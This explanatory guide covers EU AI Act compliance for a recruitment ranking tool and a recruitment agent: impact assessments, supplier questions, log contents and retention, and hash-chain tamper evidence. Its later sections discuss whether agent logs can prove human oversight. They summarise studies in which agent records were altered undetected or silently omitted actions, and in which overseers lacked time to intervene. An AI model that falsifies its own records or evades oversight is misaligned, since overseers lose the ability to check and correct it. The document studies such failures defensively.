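The hospital will normally also need a data protection impact assessment for the tool. Article 35 of the GDPR requires one when processing personal data is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. It applies to both private and public organisations, so the supermarket chain needs one too. The assessment describes the processing, examines whether it is necessary and proportionate, and sets out the risks and the measures against them. An organisation must consult the data protection authority if it cannot reduce a high risk sufficiently, but it does not routinely send the authority its assessment.

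The two assessments overlap because the GDPR also protects rights other than privacy, including freedom from discrimination. Since the Omnibus, Article 27 has expressly allowed deployers to refer to the relevant sections of the data protection assessment or copy them into the fundamental rights assessment. For the hospital, the reuse might look like this:

| Element required by Article 27 | The hospital's entry | What it can reuse |
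|---|---|---|
| Process in which it will use the system | Ranking applications before recruiters choose whom to interview | Most of the description of the processing |
| Period and frequency of use | Two years, about 3,000 applications a year | Figures on volume, if included |
| People and groups affected | Applicants, including those with foreign qualifications, disabilities or career breaks | The list of applicants, but often not the breakdown by group |
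| Specific risks of harm | Foreign-trained nurses rank too low because the tool misreads their diplomas | Discrimination risks, if the assessment went beyond privacy and security |
| Human oversight under the instructions for use | Recruiters read each CV and can change the ranking | The description of human review, checked against the instructions |
| Measures if harm occurs, including governance and complaints | Stop using the rankings, review the affected applications again, name a contact for complaints | Existing procedures, usually with additions |

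Reusing a fundamental rights assessment for data protection works less well than the reverse. Such an assessment need not cover the legal basis for processing, data minimisation, retention periods or transfers abroad, all of which the hospital has to settle under the GDPR. It may also cover people whose data the system never processes, such as the children of a parent who is refused a loan.

DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, a 64-page Catalan form, combines the two assessments. It starts with a shared description of the project and the AI system, followed by separate checks on whether the organisation needs each assessment. The hospital therefore describes the tool only once, which makes contradictions between the assessments less likely.

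### How well organisations assess these risks

There is little evidence on the quality of completed assessments because no deployer has yet had to complete one under Article 27. The closest evidence is on whether organisations know how to carry out an assessment. The EU's fundamental rights agency found in *Assessing high-risk artificial intelligence* (FRA, 2025) that many developers, sellers and users of high-risk AI lack the knowledge to check methodically how it could harm people's fundamental rights, or to reduce that harm. It also found low awareness of the different rights at stake.

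FRA based its report on interviews with providers, deployers and AI experts in several countries, including Germany and Ireland. Interviews can show what people find difficult, but not what share of assessments miss a serious risk. Researchers would need to compare completed assessments with the harm that later occurred, or have independent experts assess the same systems, to measure that share.

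The AI Office invited deployers to try the draft template on one of their own systems, with applications due by 4 December 2026. This trial may provide the first practical evidence on the template. Volunteers may be better prepared than the average deployer, so a good result would not prove that a small town could fill in the form properly. Until better evidence exists, an authority has little reason to treat a completed form as proof that the deployer found the main risks.

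### What supplier documents cannot answer

Many recruitment tools now rely on a large language model from another company, which makes it harder for the employer to get information. Punzi and colleagues, researchers in Pisa and staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, examined one such tool, which extracts information from CVs and job descriptions, compares them, scores the applicants and produces a shortlist from which recruiters make the final choice. The group divided the Act's requirements for providers into 94 checklist items with 488 questions.

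Each company in the supply chain may know less than the one before it. The developer of a general-purpose model must document the model's design and training in detail for the AI Office and national authorities. The vendor that builds a recruitment tool on the model is entitled only to a more general description, although it remains responsible for the tool's compliance. The EU's voluntary code of practice for model developers largely keeps this distinction. The employer then receives the vendor's instructions, which are limited to what the vendor knows.

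The group wrote its questions for vendors and has not yet evaluated them in user studies. It also did not test which ones an employer could answer. But several of them clearly ask for more than the chain would find in the vendor's documents:

| Question, adapted from Punzi and colleagues | Why the documents may not answer it | What the chain can do |
|---|---|---|
| Can you see how the tool calculates the score, including the parts run by other companies? | The vendor may not have access to the model's internal workings | Change one detail in a CV and compare the scores |
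| Do the explanations reflect how the tool reached the score? | A language model can produce a plausible but unreliable explanation | Remove the stated reason from the CV and see whether the score changes |
| Could changes to the outside model make the results inconsistent? | The developer may update the model outside the vendor's control | Run a fixed set of CVs every month and after each update |
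| Do the test data represent the people on whom you use the tool? | The vendor does not know the chain's applicants | Compare its applicants' languages, CV formats and jobs with the vendor's test data |
| Do recruiters interpret the scores correctly and notice errors? | The answer depends on the chain's staff and their workload | Test its own recruiters |

Better documents from the vendor and the model developer would help with the first three questions. The last two are about the chain's own applicants and recruiters, so the chain has to find the answers itself.

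The paper's suggestions for evidence include tests in which the vendor removes details from CVs and measures the effect on the score. The chain can run a similar test without seeing inside the model. It could write 200 pairs of invented CVs that are identical except that one in each pair has a two-year career break. If the CV with the break scores lower in 150 pairs, the chain has a specific question to raise with the vendor and a specific risk to record in its data protection assessment, even if it cannot explain the cause.

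Invented CVs may not reveal every problem. To check for bias by ethnicity or disability among real applicants, the chain would need sensitive data that the GDPR normally restricts. Article 4a, which the Omnibus added, allows deployers of high-risk systems to use such data to detect and correct bias if this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. The chain would have to restrict access to the data, record why it needed them and delete them afterwards. It could not pass them to the vendor, so it would need someone on staff who can do the analysis.

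Suppose the vendor answers most of the chain's questions but has no accuracy figures for CVs in other languages. The chain could record the gap in its data protection assessment and exclude the 1,200 applications in those languages from the ranking until the vendor supplies figures. Recruiters would read these applications without a score, which would take 200 hours a year at ten minutes each. The chain would also need to check that recruiters do not disadvantage these applicants by turning to the ranked list first.

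## What to log and how long to keep it

Staff have to produce most of the records in the supermarket chain's table, but the ranking tool generates the log automatically. Under three articles of the AI Act, the vendor has to build the logging function, and both the vendor and the chain have to keep the logs.

### Who must build the log and who must keep it

Article 12, reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 12 Record-keeping* (2024), requires high-risk systems to be designed so that they can automatically record events over their lifetime. The recorded events must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, let the provider monitor the system after it goes on the market, and let the deployer monitor its operation. Only the provider can fulfil this duty. If it sells a tool that logs only crashes, the deployer cannot add the missing events afterwards.

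Article 19 requires providers, and Article 26(6) requires deployers, to keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's intended purpose and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19* shows that the provision mentions data protection law in particular. Banks and other financial institutions keep these logs with the documents that financial services law already requires, so the retention periods in that law matter too.

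The Act does not define control. The ability to export the log, set its deletion date and erase it is a better test than ownership of the server, because many vendors rent their servers from a cloud company that has no interest in the logs. If the chain's administrator can do these things from a settings page, the log is probably under the chain's control, even though the vendor stores it. The vendor may also control it, in which case both have to keep it.

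If only the vendor has access to the logs, Article 19 applies to the vendor and Article 26(6) probably requires nothing of the chain. Agent Liability EU points out that a deployer cannot keep logs that the provider withholds. But the chain would still have to monitor the tool and explain its decisions without seeing the logs. Authorities can request logs directly from the provider, so an inspector might have read a log that nobody at the chain has seen.

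Under data protection law, a vendor that handles CVs on the chain's behalf normally has to follow the chain's instructions on those data. This is a reason to regard the applicant data in the log as partly under the chain's control. The contract terms on log exports are still safer, because a copy the chain has downloaded is clearly under its control.

### What the draft standards call for

The Act lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that search a crowd for wanted people. Under Article 12(3), reproduced in DATUREX (2024), the log must be able to show when each use started and ended, which reference database the system checked, which input led to a match, and who verified the result. Article 12 has no such list for recruitment, credit scoring or education.

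Technical standards are supposed to fill this gap. The European Commission has asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write one on logging, according to its *General FAQ*. Their draft, prEN 18229-1 (CEN, *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026), refers to a more technical international draft, ISO/IEC 24970, which appeared in Europe as CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) explains that the international text supplies the technical foundation and the European one connects it to the AI Act.

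Neither standard can yet give a vendor the presumption that its logging complies with the Act. National standards bodies could comment on the European draft from 28 May to 27 July 2026, according to *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a listing by Serbia's standards institute (ISS). CEN plans to publish that standard on 30 May 2027. The international text had reached its final draft by 5 June 2026, and *Artificial intelligence* (2026), an entry by the German standards institute (DIN), still lists it as a project. CEN plans to publish the European version of the international text on 14 June 2027.

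If both dates hold, vendors will have about six months before the rules for Annex III systems start. The presumption also depends on the Commission citing the standard in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission cited the quality management standard there in October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026).

The European draft is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. Following it would not prove that the chain had met its own duties, but the chain can use both drafts as a checklist when it compares products. The international draft groups the events that should trigger an entry into three categories:

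| Category | Examples in the draft | What it could mean for the ranking tool |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Software errors, unusual input, possible attacks, users' requests and their outcomes | The tool cannot read a scanned CV |
| Automated monitoring | Unwanted bias, input outside the intended range, model drift | Average scores fall by six points after an update |
| Human oversight | Interventions by people | A recruiter moves an applicant up the list |

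The European draft also counts the absence of an expected change as an event, so a log limited to things that happened would miss such events. For the chain, one could be a recruiter's review that is still missing when the rejection letter goes out.

Both drafts leave the choice of events largely to the vendor's risk assessment. In its guide for engineers, the appliedAI Institute also advises starting from that assessment and the system's intended purpose. The vendor may still choose the wrong events because, according to the international draft, nobody can fully know what matters until the system is running. After the first few months, the chain should therefore tell the vendor which questions its staff could not answer from the log.

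Under the European draft's definition of traceability, an authority or the provider must be able to reconstruct from the log how the system was functioning. The reconstruction must be good enough to verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A log without version numbers would fail this test.

The international draft suggests that each entry include a time, a source, an event type, the data themselves and a severity level. *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German technology association VDE, describes in more detail the information that the draft requires, most of which concerns errors: codes, messages, failed operations, retries and recovery steps. This information helps a technician find out why the tool crashed. But a rejected applicant will usually complain about a ranking that the tool produced without error, so the chain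 needs more than these fields.

### One complete log entry

Suppose an applicant seeks a job as a store manager in March 2028, when Article 26 applies to the tool. The chain has set the tool to label applicants with a score of 75 or more "high fit". A complete entry for the ranking could look like this:

| Field | Value | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Entry number | 2028-002431 | Lets other records refer to the entry and makes gaps visible |
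| Time | 2028-03-14, 10:42:07, UTC+1 | Shows whether the ranking came before or after an update or a decision |
| Event and severity | Application ranked; information | Separates rankings from errors and overrides |
| System version | Ranking tool 6.3.1; settings of 1 February 2028 | Identifies the software and the chain's own choices |
| Model version | Language model release of 20 January 2028 | Identifies the component from the vendor's supplier |
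| Input reference | CV 88213 and its digital fingerprint; job advert 5190, version 2 | Identifies exactly what the tool processed |
| Applicant | A-7Q4M | Links the entry to a person without giving a name |
| Output | Score 71; rank 38 of 160 | Shows what the tool produced at that moment |
| Threshold | "High fit" from 75 | Explains why the applicant received no label |
| User | Recruiter account R2 | Shows who requested the ranking |
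| Linked review record | RR-2431 | Leads to the human decision |

The time should include the time zone, because an hour's difference could reverse the apparent order of a ranking and a decision. The international draft recommends a standard format for this.

The log needs to identify the model version by a fixed release name or date. Some suppliers offer a model under a general name such as "latest" and change which model it refers to. An entry with that name would look complete, but nobody could later tell which model produced the score.

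An input reference takes less space than a copy of the CV and puts less personal data in the log. It is useful only while the CV exists, so the two need the same deletion date. The digital fingerprint is a short code calculated from the file. If the applicant later uploads a corrected CV under the same number, the codes will differ, and the chain will know that the tool scored the earlier version.

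The logged output has to include the number of applicants as well as the rank, because a score of 71 might fall from 38th to 55th place when 80 more people apply. If a recruiter opens the list a week later, the tool should create a second entry with the order displayed at that time, so that the log contains the ranking the recruiter saw.

Logging the threshold as well as the score can reveal a problem that the score alone would not show. Under the chain's four-point rule, applicants who score 71 and 75 count as equal, but only the second receives the "high fit" label. The label encourages recruiters to make a distinction that the rule forbids. An inspector could find this by comparing the two log entries with the written instruction.

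The user field gives the account that requested the ranking, but someone else may have reviewed the application. If colleagues share a password, the field does not even identify who requested the ranking. The review record therefore has to name the reviewer and give the reasons. Because the review happens later, the tool can only reserve a number for that record when it creates the entry. It should log the finished review as a new event instead of editing the old entry.

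### Storage costs and personal data

An entry like this takes up about 4 kilobytes (kB) once the tool has added its technical details, so 12,000 applications a year would need about 48 megabytes (MB). Logging ten events per application would take about 480 MB. Keeping the CVs as well, at 500 kB each, would add 6 gigabytes (GB), which fits on a cheap memory stick.

A recruitment department can hardly cite storage costs to justify deleting its logs early, but these costs matter more for systems that process video. A camera that records continuously at two megabits per second produces about 21.6 GB a day, or nearly 4,000 GB in six months. The international draft therefore lets organisations vary how often they log streaming data, for instance by logging more often during a cyberattack.

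The GDPR limits how long a deployer may keep applicants' personal data, but it also requires the deployer to be able to prove compliance. It sets no fixed number of months for either purpose.

Once Article 26 applies, the chain can rely on its legal duty to keep the logs for the first six months. Before then, it needs another justification, even for the same period. After the six months, it can usually rely on its interest in defending itself against legal claims, but only while such claims remain realistic. The right to erasure also has exceptions for legal duties and legal claims, so an applicant cannot necessarily make the chain delete the evidence on a disputed decision.

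Relying on Article 19's reference to data protection law to delete logs before the six months are over is risky unless a specific rule requires deletion, because the GDPR itself recognises legal duties as a ground for keeping data. It is easier to defend leaving personal details out of a log than deleting the log early. The ranking entry, for example, does not need the applicant's name, address or photograph.

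**Pseudonyms** reduce the harm if someone gains access to the log. The entry identifies the applicant only by the code A-7Q4M, and the chain stores the list linking codes to names separately, with fewer authorised users. The GDPR still applies because the chain can look up the name. Destroying the list does not always make the entries anonymous, since a colleague may remember who applied for the only manager's job in a small town. Without the list, the chain also cannot find the right entry when that person complains.

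**Tiered retention** means keeping different records for different periods. Time limits for discrimination claims range from a few months in some Member States to several years in others. If the limit in the chain's country is twelve months after the rejection, the chain keeps the relevant records for fifteen months, because a claim filed on the last day may take weeks to reach it.

| Record | Retention period | Reason |
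|---|---|---|
| Ranking entries, CVs and the list of codes | 15 months after the decision | Time limit for claims plus three months |
| Entries on errors, updates and settings without applicant data | Period of use plus three years | Needed to investigate recurring faults |
| Monthly totals by version, score range and outcome | Period of use plus three years | Show changes over time without individual entries |
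| Any record under a legal hold | Until the case and any appeal have ended | Evidence in a known dispute |

The chain counts the 15 months from the decision, not from the log entry. If it scores a CV in January and rejects the applicant in May, an entry kept for only six months would be gone two months after the rejection. Monthly totals can also identify people if groups are small, so the chain leaves out any group with fewer than ten applicants.

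A **legal hold** suspends deletion once the chain knows of a complaint, an investigation or a claim. A named employee should be able to order it on the day the complaint arrives and pass it on to the vendor. The hold must also cover other applicants' records, because a discrimination case depends on comparing them with the complainant's. For the store manager's job, that means all 160 applications, plus the settings and version records for the period. The employee should record the reason for the hold, review the hold regularly and restart deletion when the case ends.

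Backups need the same care, because data that the chain deletes today may survive for another 90 days if the vendor keeps backups that long. The chain should also find out what happens when storage fills up, which technical documentation should cover under the international draft. A tool that overwrites its oldest entries could destroy evidence long before its official deletion date.

### A complaint in month eight

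Suppose the chain had set the tool to delete every entry after six months. The tool ranks the applicant on 14 March 2028, and the chain rejects her on 28 April. On 14 September, the tool deletes the entry. In mid-November, she complains that the tool marked her down for a two-year break to look after her children. Under the twelve-month limit, she still has more than five months to bring a claim.

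A legal hold can no longer help, because the chain and the vendor have both deleted their copies of the scoring records on the same schedule. The chain still has a review note with the words "score too low", but not the score, the threshold or the list in which she appeared, so nobody can compare her result with those of applicants who had no career break.

Running her CV through the tool again would not recover the missing result. The vendor may have retired version 6.3.1, and scores can vary by four points even between identical runs. Neither a new score of 76 nor one of 66 would prove whether she had originally received the label.

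The retention period has to suit the system's intended purpose as well as meet the statutory minimum. The chain might argue that it kept the log for the minimum six months, but that looks short for a hiring tool if applicants have a year to sue. The European draft standard also supports a longer period. If a hazardous situation could cause irreversible harm, it requires logs to remain available until the harm can be identified and attributed. It is debatable whether losing a job opportunity is irreversible, but the draft's definition of harm does include interference with fundamental rights.

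The missing log could also hurt the chain in court. Under EU equality law, once a claimant has established facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove there was none. Without the log, the chain might be unable to do that even if it treated her fairly.

### Showing that nobody has changed the log

Even if the entry had survived, the applicant's lawyer might ask how the court could know that nobody had edited it. Claw Times, citing Help Net Security, points out that Article 12 does not explicitly require tamper-proof logs. Its report warns that whoever controls the infrastructure can edit or replace ordinary application logs without detection. The international draft mentions checks for tampering as a possible part of logging, and the European draft has a section on log protection.

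Restricting access is the first precaution. Recruiters should not be able to edit or delete entries about their own decisions, and the system should log any deletion by an administrator. An administrator could still change both an entry and the record of that change. A **hash chain** makes such changes detectable by calculating a digital fingerprint, or hash, of each entry and linking it to the previous entry's hash.

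A hash function turns data of any size into a code of fixed length. The widely used function SHA-256 produces 64 characters. The same data always give the same code, and changing a single digit produces a completely different one. Finding different data with the same code is considered practically impossible. The log can use the function, written here as H, as follows:

1. The tool adds a random number *r* to the entry *e* and calculates the entry's hash, *f* = H(*r*, *e*).
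2. It combines this with the previous link in the chain to calculate the new link: *h*₂ = H(*h*₁, *f*₂), then *h*₃ = H(*h*₂, *f*₃), and so on. The first link starts from an agreed value.
3. Every evening, it sends only the latest link to an independent time-stamping service. The service adds the date and time and signs the result.
4. To check the log, an auditor recalculates all the links from the entries and compares the last one with the signed copy.

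Suppose a day's log has three entries, and an administrator later lowers the second score from 71 to 51. With the codes shortened to four invented characters, the links change like this:

| Entry | Score | Original link | Link recalculated after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 4f1c | 4f1c |
| 2 | 71, changed to 51 | 9a07 | 1b6d |
| 3 | 80 | d3e2 | 7c58 |

If the administrator changes only the score, the stored link 9a07 no longer matches the entry. If the administrator also replaces the second and third links, the altered log would be internally consistent, but it would end in 7c58 instead of d3e2, the value the time-stamping service signed that evening. Without the outside time stamp, the hash chain would offer little protection against someone who controls the entire log.

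The service receives only a code and no applicant data. If it provides a *qualified* electronic time stamp under EU law, courts in all Member States must presume that the time is accurate and the data are unchanged, unless someone proves otherwise.

A deployer can delete a log entry and its random number without leaving a gap in the hash chain, as long as it keeps the hash *f*. An auditor can then still recalculate the later links. Without the random number in the hash, someone who knew the other fields could work out a deleted score by trying the few possible values until the hash matched. The hashes kept for a year's 12,000 entries take up less than 1 MB.

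The method has limits that the chain should know before it presents the log as proof:

- It cannot detect an entry that was false from the start. If the tool logs the wrong model version, the hash chain faithfully preserves the mistake.
- It cannot show changes made before the first time stamp. With one time stamp each evening, an administrator has up to a day to rewrite an entry.
- It reveals that the log has changed, but not who changed it or why. To recover the original, the chain needs a separate copy.
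- It cannot rule out a second log. Someone could have two versions time-stamped and later present the more favourable one, unless the service or another outsider keeps a list of all the time stamps requested.

A small employer does not need to build any of this into the tool. It can export the log each month, calculate one hash for the whole file and have that hash time-stamped. This protects the file from the day of export onward, but does not reveal changes the vendor made earlier in the month.

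A hash cannot reveal an event that the tool never logged, so the chain also needs a separate count of applications. If its careers website received 12,000 applications in a year and the log contains 11,940 unique applicant codes, the chain has to find out what happened to the other 60. The tool may have ranked them without logging the rankings, or it may never have ranked them, in which case the recruiters may not have seen them.

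## Whether a log can answer an investigator's question

Even with a complete, unaltered log, an investigator may be unable to settle the question that matters. The problem is worse with AI agents, in which a language model chooses each step and carries it out with tools such as email and databases. The same task may therefore take five steps one day and fifty the next.

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a database and then sends an external email. Each step is routine and can be harmless on its own, but together they may leak confidential data.

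Suppose the supermarket chain adds an agent to its recruitment software in 2028. The agent reads applications, answers applicants' emails, schedules interviews and sends rejections, and it can hand tasks to other agents.

### When a record is enough

In *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, Janssen (2026) proposes that a record can settle a yes-or-no question about specific events only if someone could work out the answer from it. The record must label events with the categories that matter legally, such as "health data" or "external recipient". It must also show the relation on which the answer depends, for example that a sentence in an email came from a particular file, or that a permission was still valid when the agent used it.

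The idea can be written formally. Let *w* be a possible history of events, *E*(*w*) the record it leaves, and *D*(*w*) the true answer to the question. The record answers the question if there is a procedure *f* such that

*f*(*E*(*w*)) = *D*(*w*) for every history *w* in scope.

No procedure can always answer the question correctly from the record if two histories leave the same record but have different answers, so that *E*(*w*₁) = *E*(*w*₂) but *D*(*w*₁) ≠ *D*(*w*₂). The procedure receives the same input for both histories, so it gives the same answer for both and is wrong about one. Zhao (2026) proves a version of this result in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* and concludes that a reliable auditor must answer "undecidable" in such a case.

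Janssen's criterion covers questions of the form "Did an event of type *X*, in legal category *C*, stand in relation *R* to event *Y*?" The record must contain both the link from *X* to *C* and the relation *R*, explicitly or in an equivalent form. The labels therefore need not be in the log itself; for example, a dated list of the folders that contain health data could serve instead.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a rule depends on a field that is missing from every relevant entry, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent followed the rule, however many entries the log has.

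### Four questions that a bare log cannot answer

Janssen applies the criterion to four questions. The comparison is with a bare log, which contains only what the agent did, when it did it, and whether the system permitted it. For the chain's agent, the gaps might look like this:

| Question | What the bare log shows | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Did protected data leave the organisation? | The agent emailed a file at 14:05 | That the file contained health data and the recipient was an outside staffing agency |
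| Could a human have intervened? | The agent chose to reject an applicant and sent the email | Who had authority to stop it, and how much time they had |
| Did an information barrier hold? | One agent read restricted data, and another wrote comments for recruiters | Whether the comments drew on the restricted data |
| Was delegated authority valid when the agent used it? | The agent made a job offer on a manager's behalf | Whether the manager had authorised this offer and had not withdrawn the permission |

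In simple cases, two labels per email may be enough to answer an investigator's question about protected data. The chain can log the label "health data" without the diagnosis. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) warns that detailed logs can expose private records to developers and auditors who do not need them, which is a reason not to keep a copy of everything.

**Information barriers** are harder to check. The chain may hold data on applicants' disabilities to test the ranking tool for bias, but recruiters must not see that data. If one agent reads the data and another writes comments on applicants, both may stay within their permissions. The investigator still needs to know whether any information passed from the first agent to the second.

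In its strictest form, the question is whether the comments would have been the same if the disability data had been different. An investigator cannot answer that from a log of one run, because it requires comparing several possible runs. A more practical method is to label the restricted data and pass the label on to everything the agents derive from the data. The investigator can then look for the label in the comments. Janssen notes that this tracking fails if a summary loses the link to its source, or if an employee reads something on one screen and types it into another.

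**Delegated authority** depends on the exact moment of use. The permission must exist, cover the action, and not have expired or been withdrawn. Zhao illustrates this with invented records from a firm that says "a person approves every external email". The firm's policy requires a person to approve the recipient and the attachment in advance, in a permission system separate from the agent. The records of four emails lead to different conclusions:

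| Email | What the records contain | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The permission system logged the approval four seconds before the mail server logged the delivery, and the recipient and attachment match | It complied with the policy |
| 2 | The agent logged a confirmation in its own chat window, but the permission system has no matching approval | It broke the policy, provided the permission system's log is complete |
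| 3 | The agent's entry names no approval, and the firm has lost the permission system's log for that hour | Undecidable |
| 4 | The mail server logged an email that is missing from the agent's signed log | Undecidable, because a person may have used the same account |

The second email alone disproves the firm's claim. To prove the claim, the firm would need independent records of every external email and a matching approval for each one the policy covers.

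Authority is even harder to trace when agents pass tasks to each other. Nian and colleagues point out that the log may show that one agent retrieved sensitive data but not that another had asked it to. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes the operator of the software that coordinates the agents responsible for keeping such records coherent. For the chain, that operator is probably the vendor, so the contract should cover this responsibility.

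### A timeline for human intervention

Suppose the agent rejects an applicant for a warehouse job. The full sequence of events takes 41 seconds:

| Second | Event | In the bare log? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent decides to reject the applicant | Yes |
| 2 | The software creates an alert for a recruiter | No |
| 9 | The alert appears on her screen | No |
| 30 | The mail server sends the rejection | Yes |
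| 41 | The recruiter presses the stop button | Yes |

The recruiter had 21 seconds to stop the email, because she could not react before the alert appeared. An investigator with only the bare log might conclude that she had 30 seconds and reacted too slowly. If pressing the button takes 4 seconds, she could have stopped the email with 17 seconds to spare. But if she needs at least two minutes to open the CV and check the agent's reasons, she was at least 99 seconds short of the time needed for an informed decision.

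The answer changes again if six alerts appeared at once, which would leave 3.5 seconds for each. It also changes if the recruiter's permissions covered only store jobs, because the button would have had no effect on a warehouse application. The bare log would be identical in all these cases, so nobody could tell from it whether she had a real chance to intervene.

The chain therefore needs to log when each alert appeared, who could stop the action at that moment, which other alerts were open, and when the action became irreversible. It also needs to know how long a review realistically takes, which it can measure by timing its own recruiters.

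### What the criterion does not claim

Janssen presents the criterion as necessary but not sufficient. A record with all the required labels and relations can still be false or incomplete. If it labels a medical certificate as "general correspondence", for example, an investigator would get a clear but wrong answer.

The criterion also excludes questions about fairness, robustness, explainability and transparency. Whether the ranking tool disadvantages people with career breaks depends on a pattern across many applicants, so it cannot be determined from a single event. Janssen does not argue that the AI Act requires a particular format. A bare log may satisfy at least part of the logging duty in Article 12 but fail to show that anyone could have exercised the oversight described in Article 14.

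One could object that the criterion is almost true by definition, since nobody can answer a question from a log that lacks the relevant facts. Janssen accepts that it would be trivial if organisations' existing records contained the necessary labels and relations, and proposes an experiment to test it. Three groups of experts would answer the four questions about the same cases. The first group would get only a bare log, the second would also see how events were connected, and the third would get the log, the connections and the legal labels. The criterion would fail if the first group did as well as the third on questions that depend on relations.

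The July 2026 report contains no results, and Janssen does not appear to have published any by early December. A better score for the third group would be unsurprising, because only its records contain all the necessary facts. A more useful finding would be how often experts with a bare log guess instead of admitting that they cannot tell.

### What agents' records contain in practice

Other studies suggest that the missing facts are a real problem. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) examined three public collections of recorded agent runs that researchers use for safety tests. Explicit approvals appeared in none of the 6,899 runs in the first, 6 of 483 in the second and 2 of 571 in the third. None of the collections had real timestamps, so nobody could calculate a 21-second window from them.

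Better logging would not have fixed all of this. In the largest collection, a person gives the agent one instruction and then has no further say, so there is no approval to record. An "approval" field would be of little use to the chain if its agent never asks for permission either. By contrast, the group found that in a fourth collection, where agents handle customer requests and must ask before they change anything, 52.5% of 1,980 runs contained the customer's permission before the change.

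These logs come from test collections rather than from companies that use agents. *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (2026) covers commercial tools, but only through worked examples from six of them. All six had gaps in the record of the agent's reasoning, while gaps in the records of the operator's identity, the authorisation and the policy behind a decision varied by tool. The chain should therefore ask to see a sample record before it chooses a product.

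Auditors can easily overestimate what a record proves. In *DEMM-Bench*, Solozobov (2026) built 64 artificial cases and tested simple rules for judging them. Accepting any activity trace as sufficient evidence led to overclaiming in 75% of cases, and accepting any ledger did so in 50%. Solozobov's own method, which checks each required fact separately, never led to overclaiming, but its average accuracy was only 56.25%. The cases and correct answers came from the benchmark's own rules, so the percentages may not apply to real investigations.

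The record may also be wrong from the start. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) audited sixteen agent frameworks and found that in every one, only the software that runs the agent writes the agent's record. They made one of these programs omit or invent messages in 28 runs, and the record's hash chain passed the check every time. With another program, running normally, the record was missing some of the agent's actions in 19 of 28 runs.

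Panels of three people read the records carefully but noticed only 37% of the 115 altered ones, and they wrongly suspected 10% of the unaltered ones. Comparing the record with a second log, kept outside the agent's software, worked much better. In a test with rules fixed in advance, this comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. All the runs were programming tasks of at most seven minutes, so the results might differ for a recruitment agent.

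The chain already checks its log against a separate count of applications, and it can check the agent's emails against the mail server's log in the same way. The server's log can show that an email left the company but not, without a label, whether the attachment contained health data.

### Logged approvals as proof of oversight

Kaptein and colleagues are more optimistic about what a log can prove. They propose software that checks each step before the agent takes it, taking into account everything the agent has done so far. The software can allow the step, block it, or pause it until a person approves. The log records the step, the version of the rules, the result of the check and the human decision. In their view, this record documents active oversight, and pausing for approval directly implements Article 14. Kaptein and Khan are affiliated with Kyvvu, which develops such software.

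Such a log can come much closer to Janssen's criterion than a bare log because it can connect an email to the data the agent read earlier and to the approval it received. It also seems to add little delay, since Nian and colleagues report that a similar check added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per action. But Kaptein and colleagues have not settled how much information an agent should return when another agent delegates a task to it, so questions about delegated authority may remain open.

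Human time is the scarcer resource. If the chain's agent requested five approvals for each of 12,000 applications, three recruiters would each receive about 91 requests per working day. At two minutes per request, each recruiter would spend about three hours a day on approvals, on top of the three hours they already spend reading applications.

The way the software combines its rules can increase the number of approval requests. If each rule gives a probability *p* that a step is a violation, the combined score is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ). Ten rules that each give 5% produce a combined score of about 40%, so the software may require approval even though no single rule indicates a serious risk. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that Kyvvu's scores are not yet measured probabilities.

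They accept that sending every action to a reviewer would satisfy the letter of Article 14 but defeat its purpose. A logged approval shows that someone used an account to approve a step at a certain time, but not that the person understood the step or had time to consider it.

### Whether Article 14 suits agents

In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) doubt that Article 14 can work for agents at all. Article 14 depends on overseers being able to understand a system's behaviour while it runs and to halt or reverse it. Agents may act too fast for that, especially when several of them interact, and people have a limited understanding of how agents reach decisions. An automatic shutdown works only if someone has foreseen what should trigger it. Reversal requires a safe earlier state, which may not exist after an irreversible action.

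They also argue that the Act does not require deployers to carry out the oversight measures that providers specify. This seems too strong, because Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions for use, which must describe those measures. The criticism still applies where the instructions are vague.

The objection about speed is convincing for agents that lose their value if they have to wait, such as those that respond to cyberattacks within seconds. It is weaker for recruitment, where a rejection can wait until the next morning. Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems, and many agents are not high-risk. Where it does apply, the provider's duty to design for oversight may mean slowing the agent down.

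The three positions are more compatible than they seem. Software that pauses an agent can give a recruiter the time that Gardhouse and colleagues fear she will not have, and Janssen's criterion helps identify what the log must contain to prove that she had it. A log showing that nobody had enough time is still useful evidence, but it counts against the deployer.

The chain lets its agent schedule interviews without approval because a recruiter can easily move an appointment. It holds every rejection until a recruiter releases it, and logs when the recruiter received the case, which permissions she had and when the rejection email left the mail server.

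## Recording who reviewed a decision and what they did

The supermarket chain needs a record of what the recruiter saw, what she decided and why, to show that she considered an application before rejecting it. The AI Act does not specify what this record must contain, so the chain has to work that out from the legal tests that the review must pass.

### The legal tests

Article 14 concerns the design of the tool. Under the text published by the European Commission, the vendor can build oversight measures into the tool, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The vendor can prove its part with design documents. The chain has to show that its recruiters can use these measures. A button for changing a ranking is poor evidence if the recruiters' accounts lack permission to use it.

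Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but the Act defines none of the four. CEN's draft standard on transparency and human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is mainly for providers, like the draft on logging, so it may not specify how an employer proves a recruiter's authority.

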